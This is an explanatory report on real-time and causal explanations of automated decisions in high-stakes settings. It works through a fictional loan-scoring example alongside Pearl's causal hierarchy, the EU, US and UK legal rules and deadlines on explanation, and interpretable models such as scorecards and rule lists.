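# Real-time and causal explanations of automated decisions in high-stakes settings

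## What is being explained, to whom and by when

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a system gave a particular output, addressed to a particular person for a purpose. For instance, a loan applicant may ask why a bank's scoring system refused them. Hospitals, payment networks and carmakers also run systems that prompt this question, and research on how to answer it is called explainable AI. People who ask usually want an answer that names causes and arrives in time to use, but both requirements are ambiguous.

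Suppose the bank's system computes

score = income + 2 × savings,

with income in thousands of euros a month and savings in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 10. The applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1, so the score is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. The average applicant has an income of 5 and savings of 2.5, and scores exactly 10. The case is fictional and the rule much cruder than a real lender's, but a reader can check every explanation of it by hand.

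This rule is an interpretable model, which means a person can read and follow it. The explanation is the rule with the numbers put in: "Four plus twice one makes six, and you needed ten." Other models combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading. For those, developers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes. If the bank's formula were inside such a model, a procedure that could only submit altered applications and record the scores might output: "Each extra €10,000 of savings adds 2 points, and each extra €1,000 of monthly income adds 1."

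A feature attribution is a list of numbers saying how much each input contributed to one output. In this case it would tell the applicant, "Compared with the average applicant, your income lowered your score by 1 point and your savings lowered it by 3." Income is 1 below average, and savings are 1.5 below and count double, so together they account for the gap between the average score of 10 and the applicant's 6. When inputs interact, it is less obvious how to divide the gap. One common way is to use the Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, for example, "With savings of €30,000 instead of €10,000, you would have had the loan." Both explanations are true of the same refusal. The counterfactual gives the applicant a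 target, which the attribution does not, but it leaves out how the applicant compares with other people.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, draws a further distinction between local explanations, which concern one result, and global explanations, which concern the whole model. If the bank printed its formula in a brochure, that would be a global explanation. The applicant's minus 1 and minus 3 are a local explanation, which is the kind a refused person generally asks for.

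Work on explaining automated decisions began before the models that now make it urgent. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules that people had written by hand, so it could show which ones had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks learn from data instead, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained networks. Interest revived in the 2010s, partly because of public concern about bias in criminal sentencing and credit. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades.

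### Who is asking

When a bank uses an automated score to decide on a loan, the applicant is the affected person and needs to know whether to object or what to change. The loan officer who sees the score is the operator and needs to know whether to override it. Much later, an auditor or a court may ask whether the bank applied its rule as it claimed, and to everyone alike. An explanation is of little use to the auditor without a reliable record to support it.

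These needs differ even within one firm. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) applies a scheme for rating explanation methods to fraud detection. It distinguishes fraud analysts, who read feature-level evidence to override decisions, from customer-service staff, who need a non-technical reason they can lawfully give a cardholder. The scheme combines both groups into a single user score, which the paper lists as a weakness.

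*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a system for detecting money laundering in instant bank transfers, serves investigators and auditors differently. Investigators get counterfactual statements, for example that removing two particular payments would bring the score below the threshold. Abolfadl prefers these because investigators can check them against the account, which they can't do with a list of contributions to the score. For auditors, the system logs every decision with the model version and the explanation shown at the time, since an explanation reconstructed months later could differ from what the investigator saw. Each log entry depends on the one before it, so tampering leaves a trace.

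The giver and the receiver of an explanation may also want different things from it. Miller notes that someone who wants to create trust could do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause. He raises this as a possible design choice, but in a loan refusal it looks more like a hazard, since the bank has an interest in giving whichever reason stops the applicant's questions.

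### Three meanings of "real-time"

A real-time explanation is one available soon enough to use in the decision it explains. People use the term "real-time" for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The narrowest meaning of "real-time" is that the system computes the explanation in the time the decision itself takes. Card-fraud checks are the extreme case. Visa's *Risk Essentials*, a product page, says Visa evaluates more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond. In February 2024, Mastercard claimed that its own system took under 50 milliseconds, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%*. Both figures come from the companies themselves and cover only scoring transactions, not explaining the scores.

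Bank transfers allow more time, because EU rules give an instant payment ten seconds to complete. Abolfadl set a limit of 200 milliseconds for the whole process and found that explanation by search took a median of 575.6 milliseconds, nearly three times the limit. A small model trained to imitate the search took 2.38 milliseconds. It is still unclear whether the model's explanations are any good, because half or more of the 57 explained cases offered at most one candidate link between accounts to cite, so the two methods could hardly disagree. Abolfadl reports the comparison as a null result. The payments were also simulated. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* also uses a limit of 200 milliseconds, and excludes one method, the extraction of readable rules, from the live system on speed alone.

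Researchers who report that an explanation method is fast nearly always mean that it runs quickly for a fixed input, model and dataset on specified hardware. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, finds that most of them measure speed this way.

That figure does not show whether the explanation arrives while the recipient can still act. For an intensive-care alert, the time available depends on the patient's condition. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing clinical decision support before deployment, objects to a two-second delay because it does not fit the refresh of a dashboard. It also objects to explanations that highlight different features for nearly identical patients, since a clinician cannot build a consistent judgment on them. Its test counts how often a patient's most important feature is among the three that matter most across all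 patients. This measure is debatable because a patient who is ill in an unusual way ought to have an unusual explanation, which would lower the score.

A car that brakes for an obstacle at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second. No passenger can read a reason and respond to it before the brakes act, so the car has to act first and explain later. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) proposes the same order for defending networks of connected devices against attack, which also requires fast responses. The controller applies a cautious, reversible measure, such as slowing the traffic of a suspicious camera, while a parallel process prepares the explanation. An administrator then uses the explanation to confirm, extend or undo the measure. The paper presents a design and does not claim that anyone has yet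 implemented the explanation methods it names. The design also depends heavily on the first measure being reversible. Nobody can undo hard braking in front of a lorry, so in the car's case the explanation mostly serves the driver deciding whether to keep using the system, and whoever investigates a crash.

The loan applicant has days or weeks to send in a corrected payslip or try another bank, so it matters little whether the explanation takes a millisecond or an hour to compute. The law and the seller of the house set the time limits.

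The third property is that the explanation stays current as the model changes. A bank that retrains its model in spring cannot keep giving explanations computed for the winter version, and even a very small change can matter. Abolfadl converted a trained fraud model to another file format, which altered the average score by less than one ten-millionth. But on 303,129 test payments the conversion changed 774 decisions, and the number of alerts rose by 12 per cent, from 6,458 to 7,232. For those 774 payments, an explanation computed on the original model would have explained a decision that the converted model did not make.

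The evidence behind a decision can also be out of date. *IoXT* (2026), on explanation in networks of connected devices, separately measures how long it takes to reconstruct an explanation after someone asks and how old the newest evidence was when the system acted. A bank could instantly give the applicant an explanation for a decision that relied on a savings balance from last year.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

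The word "cause" also needs to be used carefully. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions are about what we can infer from one observation about another, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions are about what happens if somebody sets a variable from outside, written do(X = x), such as what would happen if a shop doubled its price. Old sales figures do not answer this, because earlier price rises happened under other market conditions. Counterfactual questions look back at a particular case, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished his degree, given his actual earnings and his two years of college.

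A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced by its causes and by background factors. For the loan, one equation will do:

savings = 0.5 × income + personal factor.

The personal factor stands for everything apart from income that affects savings, such as rent, an inheritance or a sick parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls this an "error variable". It is 0 for the average applicant and −1 for this applicant, because 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. The equation describes causation in one direction only, from income to savings.

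The three levels now give different answers. Someone who observes that an applicant has large savings has reason to guess that their income is also high, but someone who gives an applicant large savings does not. If an aunt gives our applicant €10,000, that is the intervention do(savings = 2). To calculate its effect, we replace the savings equation with "savings = 2" and leave everything else unchanged. Income stays at 4, and the score becomes 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

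The counterfactual question is whether this applicant would have got the loan with an income of 5. The applicant's record shows a personal factor of −1. If we keep that factor, savings come to 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score to 5 + 2 × 1.5 = 8, so the loan would still be refused. Setting every applicant's income to 5 would instead give average savings of 2.5 and an average score of 10, which would suggest approval. Changing only the income box on the form would give this applicant a score of 7, because the scoring formula contains no link from income to savings. The causes of a model's output therefore differ from causes in the world. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions by direction in time, with the former typically about the future and the latter about events that have already happened.

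*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) stresses that every step up this ladder requires stronger assumptions or better data. Records alone do not establish the effect of an intervention, but records plus an assumption sometimes do. Suppose that a third variable Z, say the region where people live, is the only thing that influences both X and Y. Then, as Pearl shows,

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summed over the values of Z.

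This means comparing people within each region, then weighting the regions by size. In this example, no data could confirm or refute the assumption about Z. Counterfactuals are harder still to verify. Even a perfect experiment cannot show how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient on the same occasion. The applicant's 8 therefore depends on the 0.5 in the equation and on the assumption that a higher income would have left the personal factor unchanged.

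### Why people want causes

Causal explanations require a lot, but one reason to want them is that they help people decide what to do. If applicants who phone the branch get more loans, that is a reason to phone only if the calls cause the approvals.

Contesting a decision also requires knowing what caused it. Pearl points out that civil courts hold a defendant liable if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action. Suppose the bank recorded savings of 1 when the true figure was 2. With the correct figure, the score is 8 and the bank still refuses the loan. If the true figure had been 3, the error would have caused the refusal.

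Engineers look for faults in the same way, by changing one thing and watching another. One test of Abolfadl's system rewrote all events from a given payment onwards and checked that no value computed earlier had changed. The test suite found three faults that human code reviewers had missed, including one that gave every account a fabricated earlier payment.

Knowing the causes also helps with prediction when conditions change. If rents rise and people start to save 0.3 of their income instead of 0.5, anyone who has the savings equation can see which number to change. A record of past correlations does not show which part of the process has shifted. Pearl argued in 2018 that this is why robustness to new conditions requires a causal model of the environment.

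People also seem to think about causes by imagining alternatives. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes while they watched two balls collide near a gate. When asked what would have happened without the collision, participants traced with their eyes the path the ball would have taken.

Miller concludes from a survey of more than 250 publications that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing (the fact) happened and not another that they expected (the foil). What counts as an answer depends on the foil. The answer to "Why did you refuse me and not approve me?" is that savings were 2 short of what an income of 4 requires. Income cannot be the answer to "Why me and not my colleague, who earns the same?" The answer to "Why now, when you approved me last year?" may involve neither income nor savings, for example if the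 bank has raised its threshold.

Miller also finds that people select one or two causes from a great many, with predictable biases, and fit explanations to what they think the listener already believes. A statistical generalisation such as "applicants like you often default" tends to leave people unsatisfied unless it comes with a cause. Miller argues that displaying a causal chain does not amount to explaining, because the recipient still has to select among the causes.

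Most of this evidence concerns people explaining things to people, so applying it to machines is an argument by analogy, though a plausible one. The evidence also fits some recipients better than others. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that some why-questions have no foil and call for an unbroken causal chain, and an auditor's question often looks like one of these.

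Contrast makes the task easier for the affected person. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter companion to Miller's survey, notes that one need only understand the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. Applicants rarely state their foil, however. A loan officer can ask what they had in mind, but an automated letter has to rely on a guess. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed with affected people in mind, is contrastive in Miller's sense because it names the changes that would have produced the other outcome. For the loan, that outcome is approval, which is probably the right guess for most applicants, though not for the one who was asking about the colleague.

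## What the law requires to be explained, and when

The law requires less than the real-time or causal explanations of automated decisions that commentators sometimes say it demands. Most of the rules below give a bank weeks to explain a refusal, and under several the time limit starts only when the applicant asks for an explanation. The bank usually has to say truthfully which data and criteria led to the output, which is a causal question about its own system. But none of these rules requires it to know why the applicant's savings are low, or whether low savings make people default.

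### Access under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's recitals (introductory notes on its purpose) give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if legislation authorises it or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

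Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to such a decision to request "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decision's significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 also require the bank to provide this kind of information without being asked.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals guide interpretation and create no rights by themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, doubted that the GDPR contained such a right, although others had widely announced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The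 right covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person asking.

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer the judgment calls CK. Her automated rating from the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet was too low. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

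An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify giving so little information. The firm sent nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to hand over. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won, and the Vienna court then still had to apply the answer.

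An expert appointed by the Vienna court had drawn up a list of minimum information that included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after her own score, so that CK could check the information.

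The Court of Justice instead held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The firm must give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

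The Court objects to a complex formula sent on its own. The fictional bank's rule is short enough to state in a letter with the applicant's numbers filled in, and that would probably satisfy the Court. A letter that did the same for a rule with three hundred terms would fail, even though it would be just as accurate.

### The kind of cause the Court has in mind

For credit profiling, the Court of Justice suggests in the judgment that the person be told how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court says only that the Vienna court "could" find this sufficient, so a firm may choose another form.

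The suggestion concerns changes in the data the system used, which is narrower than changes in the applicant's life. Suppose the bank writes, "With your present savings, you would have needed a monthly income of €8,000." That is correct under the formula, since 8 + 2 × 1 = 10. But savings in this example depend partly on income. If this applicant had earned €6,000, savings would have been 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 and the score would have been 6 + 2 × 2 = 10, which is enough to get the loan.

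The bank's letter changes one entry on the form and holds the other fixed, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it must do more. To give the second figure, the bank would need a structural causal model of how its applicants save, which it may well not have. So the judgment requires the bank to explain what produced the output, but leaves open whether it must also explain what would have made the applicant different.

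The word "actually" matters more in practice. It requires the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must match how the system reached its output. The Vienna court suspected that Dun & Bradstreet's account was unfaithful, since CK's favourable score could hardly explain a refusal. The Court of Justice held that if there was a second, "actual" profiling with a different result, the firm would have to explain how it arrived at that result and why it differed from the one CK received.

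CK still has few ways to check such an explanation herself. The Vienna court had pointed out that the right would be worthless if firms could give incorrect information unnoticed. Under the judgment, people can check their personal data through the general right of access in Article 15(1), so an applicant can discover that the bank recorded savings of 1 when the true figure was 2. It is harder to establish from one decision whether the bank really doubled the savings figure, which is presumably why the expert wanted to see other people's scores.

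*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, describes the duty slightly more broadly. It says that people must be able to understand how the system used their data, as well as which data it used. The release is not binding, but this reading fits the judgment's reference to procedure and principles.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally ruled out access that would compromise a business or trade secret.

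The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion of this kind. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the affected person may see. Recital 63 also allows for trade secrets, but says that the result should not be a refusal to provide all information.

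This arrangement makes it harder for a firm to decide alone what it can keep secret, but it is slow. An applicant who wants to buy a house this month gains little from a balancing exercise that begins after the bank has refused to explain its decision.

### What the Dutch regulator proposes

The judgment leaves firms to work out what a good explanation looks like. The Dutch data protection authority tried to answer that in draft guidelines of April 2026, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises. The draft separates general explanations from personal ones. A firm should give the general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision, for example while someone fills in an application form. This explanation covers the categories of data the system may use and their overall weight. The firm should give the personal explanation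 on request. It covers the data used in the person's case, the weight of the factors, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome.

In its general explanation, the fictional bank would state that €10,000 of savings counts twice as much as €1,000 of monthly income and that approval requires 10 points. In the personal explanation, it would add the applicant's own figures of 4, 1 and 6. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the bank would normally have one month to answer a request. It could take up to two more months if the request was complex, provided it announced the extension within the first month.

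The regulator wants explanations to include weights, steps and intermediate scores, which can soon add up to the kind of unreadable document the Court rejected. Its draft therefore proposes presenting the material in layers. According to Hogan Lovells, the first layer would state the decision, the person's rights and the data that mattered most, and the reader could click through to the detail. The regulator also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" unclear. For example, a bank that writes "your savings may have played a role" doesn't tell the applicant whether their savings affected the decision.

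The draft sorts models by how easily people can follow them. PPC Land reports the example of a model that prices houses in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. Such a model is easy to explain because output changes in proportion to input, always in the same direction, and few factors interact. The fictional loan formula also meets all three conditions.

For more complicated models, the regulator discusses feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. It warns that either may need additional information, and cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique complete enough to give a person control over the decision. It sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models, so an organisation must establish whether it can explain the decisions before using one. The Court has also refused to accept complexity as an excuse. Together, these positions imply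 that a bank that cannot explain a model should not let it refuse loans on its own. However, the draft is one national regulator's reading, and courts may disagree with it.

The regulator also rejects a large language model's explanations of its own answers, because the model cannot inspect its own parameters or training. In the regulator's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The addition is true and supports the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model produced it. By this reasoning, a bank could not meet its duty by asking a chatbot why it had refused someone a loan and forwarding the reply.

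A Finnish case in the draft shows what a counterfactual explanation can reveal. After a lender automatically refused him a loan, a man asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A statement that the lender had considered "demographic factors" would have concealed this. But he had to ask for the explanation, and in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, which PPC Land also reports, nearly two in five did not know that they could request human intervention in an automated decision.

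Companies sometimes fear that people will use explanations to game the system, for example by borrowing money for a week once they learn that savings count double. Under the draft, the risk of manipulation and the need to protect trade secrets can justify a shorter explanation. According to Hogan Lovells, the company must identify a concrete interest rather than a general worry, explain as much as it can, and tell the person that it has left something out and why.

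As far as the public record shows, the guidance is not final. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, the regulator is processing responses to a consultation that closed on 26 May. The guidance was due to be published later in the year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for a workshop the regulator held in May.

A proposed article in the Dutch financial conduct rules would also entitle lenders' customers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation". The wording differs from the GDPR's, but an official document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication site, describes the right as materially the same.

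### Decisions that a person makes with a machine's help

If the loan officer reads the score, considers the file and refuses the loan, the decision is no longer solely automated and the GDPR right may not apply. But in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it, so an officer's signature would change little if the officer always follows the score. When the officer actually makes the decision, the EU's AI Act provides some of the protection that the GDPR does not.

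Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

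Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows which systems Article 86 covers. Annex III, the relevant list, includes systems that assess creditworthiness, such as those used on loan applicants, but leaves out those that detect financial fraud, such as one that blocks a cardholder's payment. The list also includes emergency triage of patients and safety components in road traffic, but Article 86 excludes the road traffic components. Most medical AI comes under the Act through a different annex, on product legislation, to which Article 86 does not extend. A patient whose doctor acted on an intensive-care alert would therefore generally have no right to an explanation under that article.

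Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a recent amendment moved the obligations for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. This did not delay Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

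It may apply to very little. Under Article 111(2), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts the bank's current scoring system and any it buys before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

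A bank could also argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, because the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that lawmakers postponed three sections by name and could have named this article too. The applicant has the better argument on the starting date, but Article 111(2) is difficult to overcome. There appears to be no official ruling on the point, so an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR for now.

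The amendment to the AI Act did not change the GDPR, but a separate set of Digital Omnibus proposals would alter the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. PPC Land reports that the Dutch government warned in November 2025 that some of these changes would undermine core principles of data protection. In April 2026, PPC Land described the negotiations as contested.

### Explanations for the operator

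Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output, and to supply instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

These provisions come closest to requiring real-time explanation, because a loan officer cannot sensibly override a score they do not understand. But neither article requires an explanation with every output or sets a time limit in seconds. A developer might comply with good instructions, a display of uncertainty and training for staff. The amended Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces also requires technical documentation to include an assessment of the measures needed to help users interpret outputs. Both articles are in the postponed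 part, so they will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply when a creditor refuses an application or takes certain other adverse actions, whether a person or a program made the decision. The creditor must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the creditor has 30 days to provide them.

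Under Regulation B, a creditor cannot explain a credit denial by saying "you failed to reach the required score." The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and that the creditor may not leave out a principal reason. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary allows several methods of selecting reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. The fictional applicant scored 3 points below average on savings and 1 point below on income, so the notice would list savings first. This method is the feature attribution described in the previous section, although the rule was written for scorecards that lenders could add up by hand.

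According to the commentary, the notice does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A creditor may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. Our applicant might receive a letter that lists only "savings", with no figure to aim for. A European bank that followed the Court of Justice's suggestion would tell them that savings of €30,000 would have been enough. The American rule gets applicants an explanation sooner, because they do not have to request one, but it can leave them with less to act on.

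The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a May 2022 circular on complex models that creditors may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau warned creditors against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when it did not reflect the real reason. The circulars interpret the regulation and add no new duties, so the requirement to give specific reasons would still apply if the bureau withdrew them.

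### New state rules

Colorado's law is broader but less demanding about what an explanation must contain. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a legal publisher's overview, describes the law, SB 26-189, which the state adopted in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI act. From 1 January 2027, it will cover technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people. When such a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to give them a plain-language description of the technology's role. The person can also ask to see and correct certain personal data, and to have a human reconsider the decision as far as is commercially reasonable.

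A description of the technology's role gives much less information than a causal explanation. "An automated score contributed to our decision" might describe the role accurately without showing the applicant what to change. For loans, Regulation B also applies and requires the lender to give the missing reasons.

It is unclear when Colorado can enforce the law. A federal court order of April 2026 bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement actions over violations that occur before a cut-off date, set at 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The challenger need not file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final implementing rules. The order covers both the original act and its replacement. As The Legal 500 points out, the order does not invalidate the statute, so companies still have to decide whether to comply from January.

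California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on the same date for existing uses. They cover significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing, healthcare and financial services, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A decision with a human reviewer is exempt only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Consumers can request information about the technology's logic and the outcome it produced for them. The general deadline for answering such requests under California's privacy law is 45 days, which a business can extend by another 45.

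Under California's test for a human reviewer, a company that wants its process to count as human has an indirect reason to explain a score to its staff before they decide. A loan officer who cannot tell why the score is 6 would have trouble showing that they understood and evaluated it. The company could instead accept that the process is automated and take the time the law allows for an explanation.

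### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They give organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

The organisation must give the affected person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The new articles do not define how detailed that information must be or set a deadline for providing it. The organisation must normally answer a separate access request within a month, as in the EU. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account but are not bound by it, so a British applicant cannot be sure of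 an explanation as full as the one the Court of Justice described.

### When a clinician has no time to review the reasons

US medical law deals most directly with the time available for an explanation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. It also must not analyse medical images or signals from certain devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices, can oversee software that fails these conditions.

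The FDA concluded in its 2022 guidance that software for time-critical decisions does not qualify. A doctor responding to an alarm about a rapidly deteriorating patient is unlikely to have time to study the software's reasoning, and is more likely to accept its recommendation. The agency's January 2026 revision was more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but it could not remove the condition of independent review, because Congress put that condition in the statute. Software that leaves no time for review will therefore have difficulty meeting the condition, however good its explanation is.

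The law treats the lack of time to review an intensive-care alert as a reason to supervise the product, and does not require its maker to produce an explanation within seconds. This is probably sensible, since an explanation that nobody can read before acting offers the patient little protection. The statute concerns only what the clinician can review and gives the patient no right to an explanation.

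The deadlines below are hard to compare directly because some run from the application, some from the decision, and some from a request that the person may never think to make.

| Rule | Recipient | What the recipient gets | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Affected person | General information about the logic involved | On collection of the data, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere |
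| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Affected person, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | One month, plus up to two for complex requests |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated; in application since 2 August 2026 on the wording, with a wide exemption for existing systems |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation and staff using the system | Means to interpret, override and stop it | Before and during use, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
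| US Regulation B | Credit applicant | Specific principal reasons for refusal | 30 days from a completed application, or 30 days from a request for reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Affected person | Plain-language description of the technology's role | 30 days after an adverse outcome, from 1 January 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Consumer, on request | Information about the logic and the outcome | 45 days, plus up to 45 more, from 1 January 2027 |
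| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Affected person | Information about the decision | None stated; one month for an access request |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Clinician | The basis for a recommendation | In time for independent review; otherwise the software may count as a device |

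## Computing an explanation within the time of a decision

Speed matters when an explanation has to arrive together with the score, for example when an analyst must release or block a payment while the customer waits. The computer then has milliseconds, or at most a few seconds, to produce the explanation, whereas a bank that has 30 days to state its reasons can use the slowest method available. Developers can meet the shorter deadline either by choosing a model that needs no separate explanation or by finding a faster way to explain one that does.

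### Models that come with their explanation

The fictional bank's formula calculates separate points for income and savings, then adds them to get the score. Those points are the explanation, so it is ready before the score is. Lenders call a table of such points a scorecard.

An additive model replaces each multiplication with a curve, so that the first €10,000 of savings can count for more than the fifth. One popular type, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns the curves from data and adds some terms for pairs of inputs. To explain a score, the bank reads the height of each curve at the applicant's values. With a list of if-then rules, the explanation is the first rule that fits the case.

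Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should use interpretable models whenever a decision can seriously harm someone. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or its owner keeps it secret. She mainly objects that an explanation made afterwards must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the black box on every input could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell that it is wrong.

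An explanation can also predict the output correctly for the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the American data she discusses. A second model that imitates the first might produce the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The second model could be accurate even though the first never used race.

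She also has practical objections. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of the forms contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know how the score is calculated may not realise they should allow for that.

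Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

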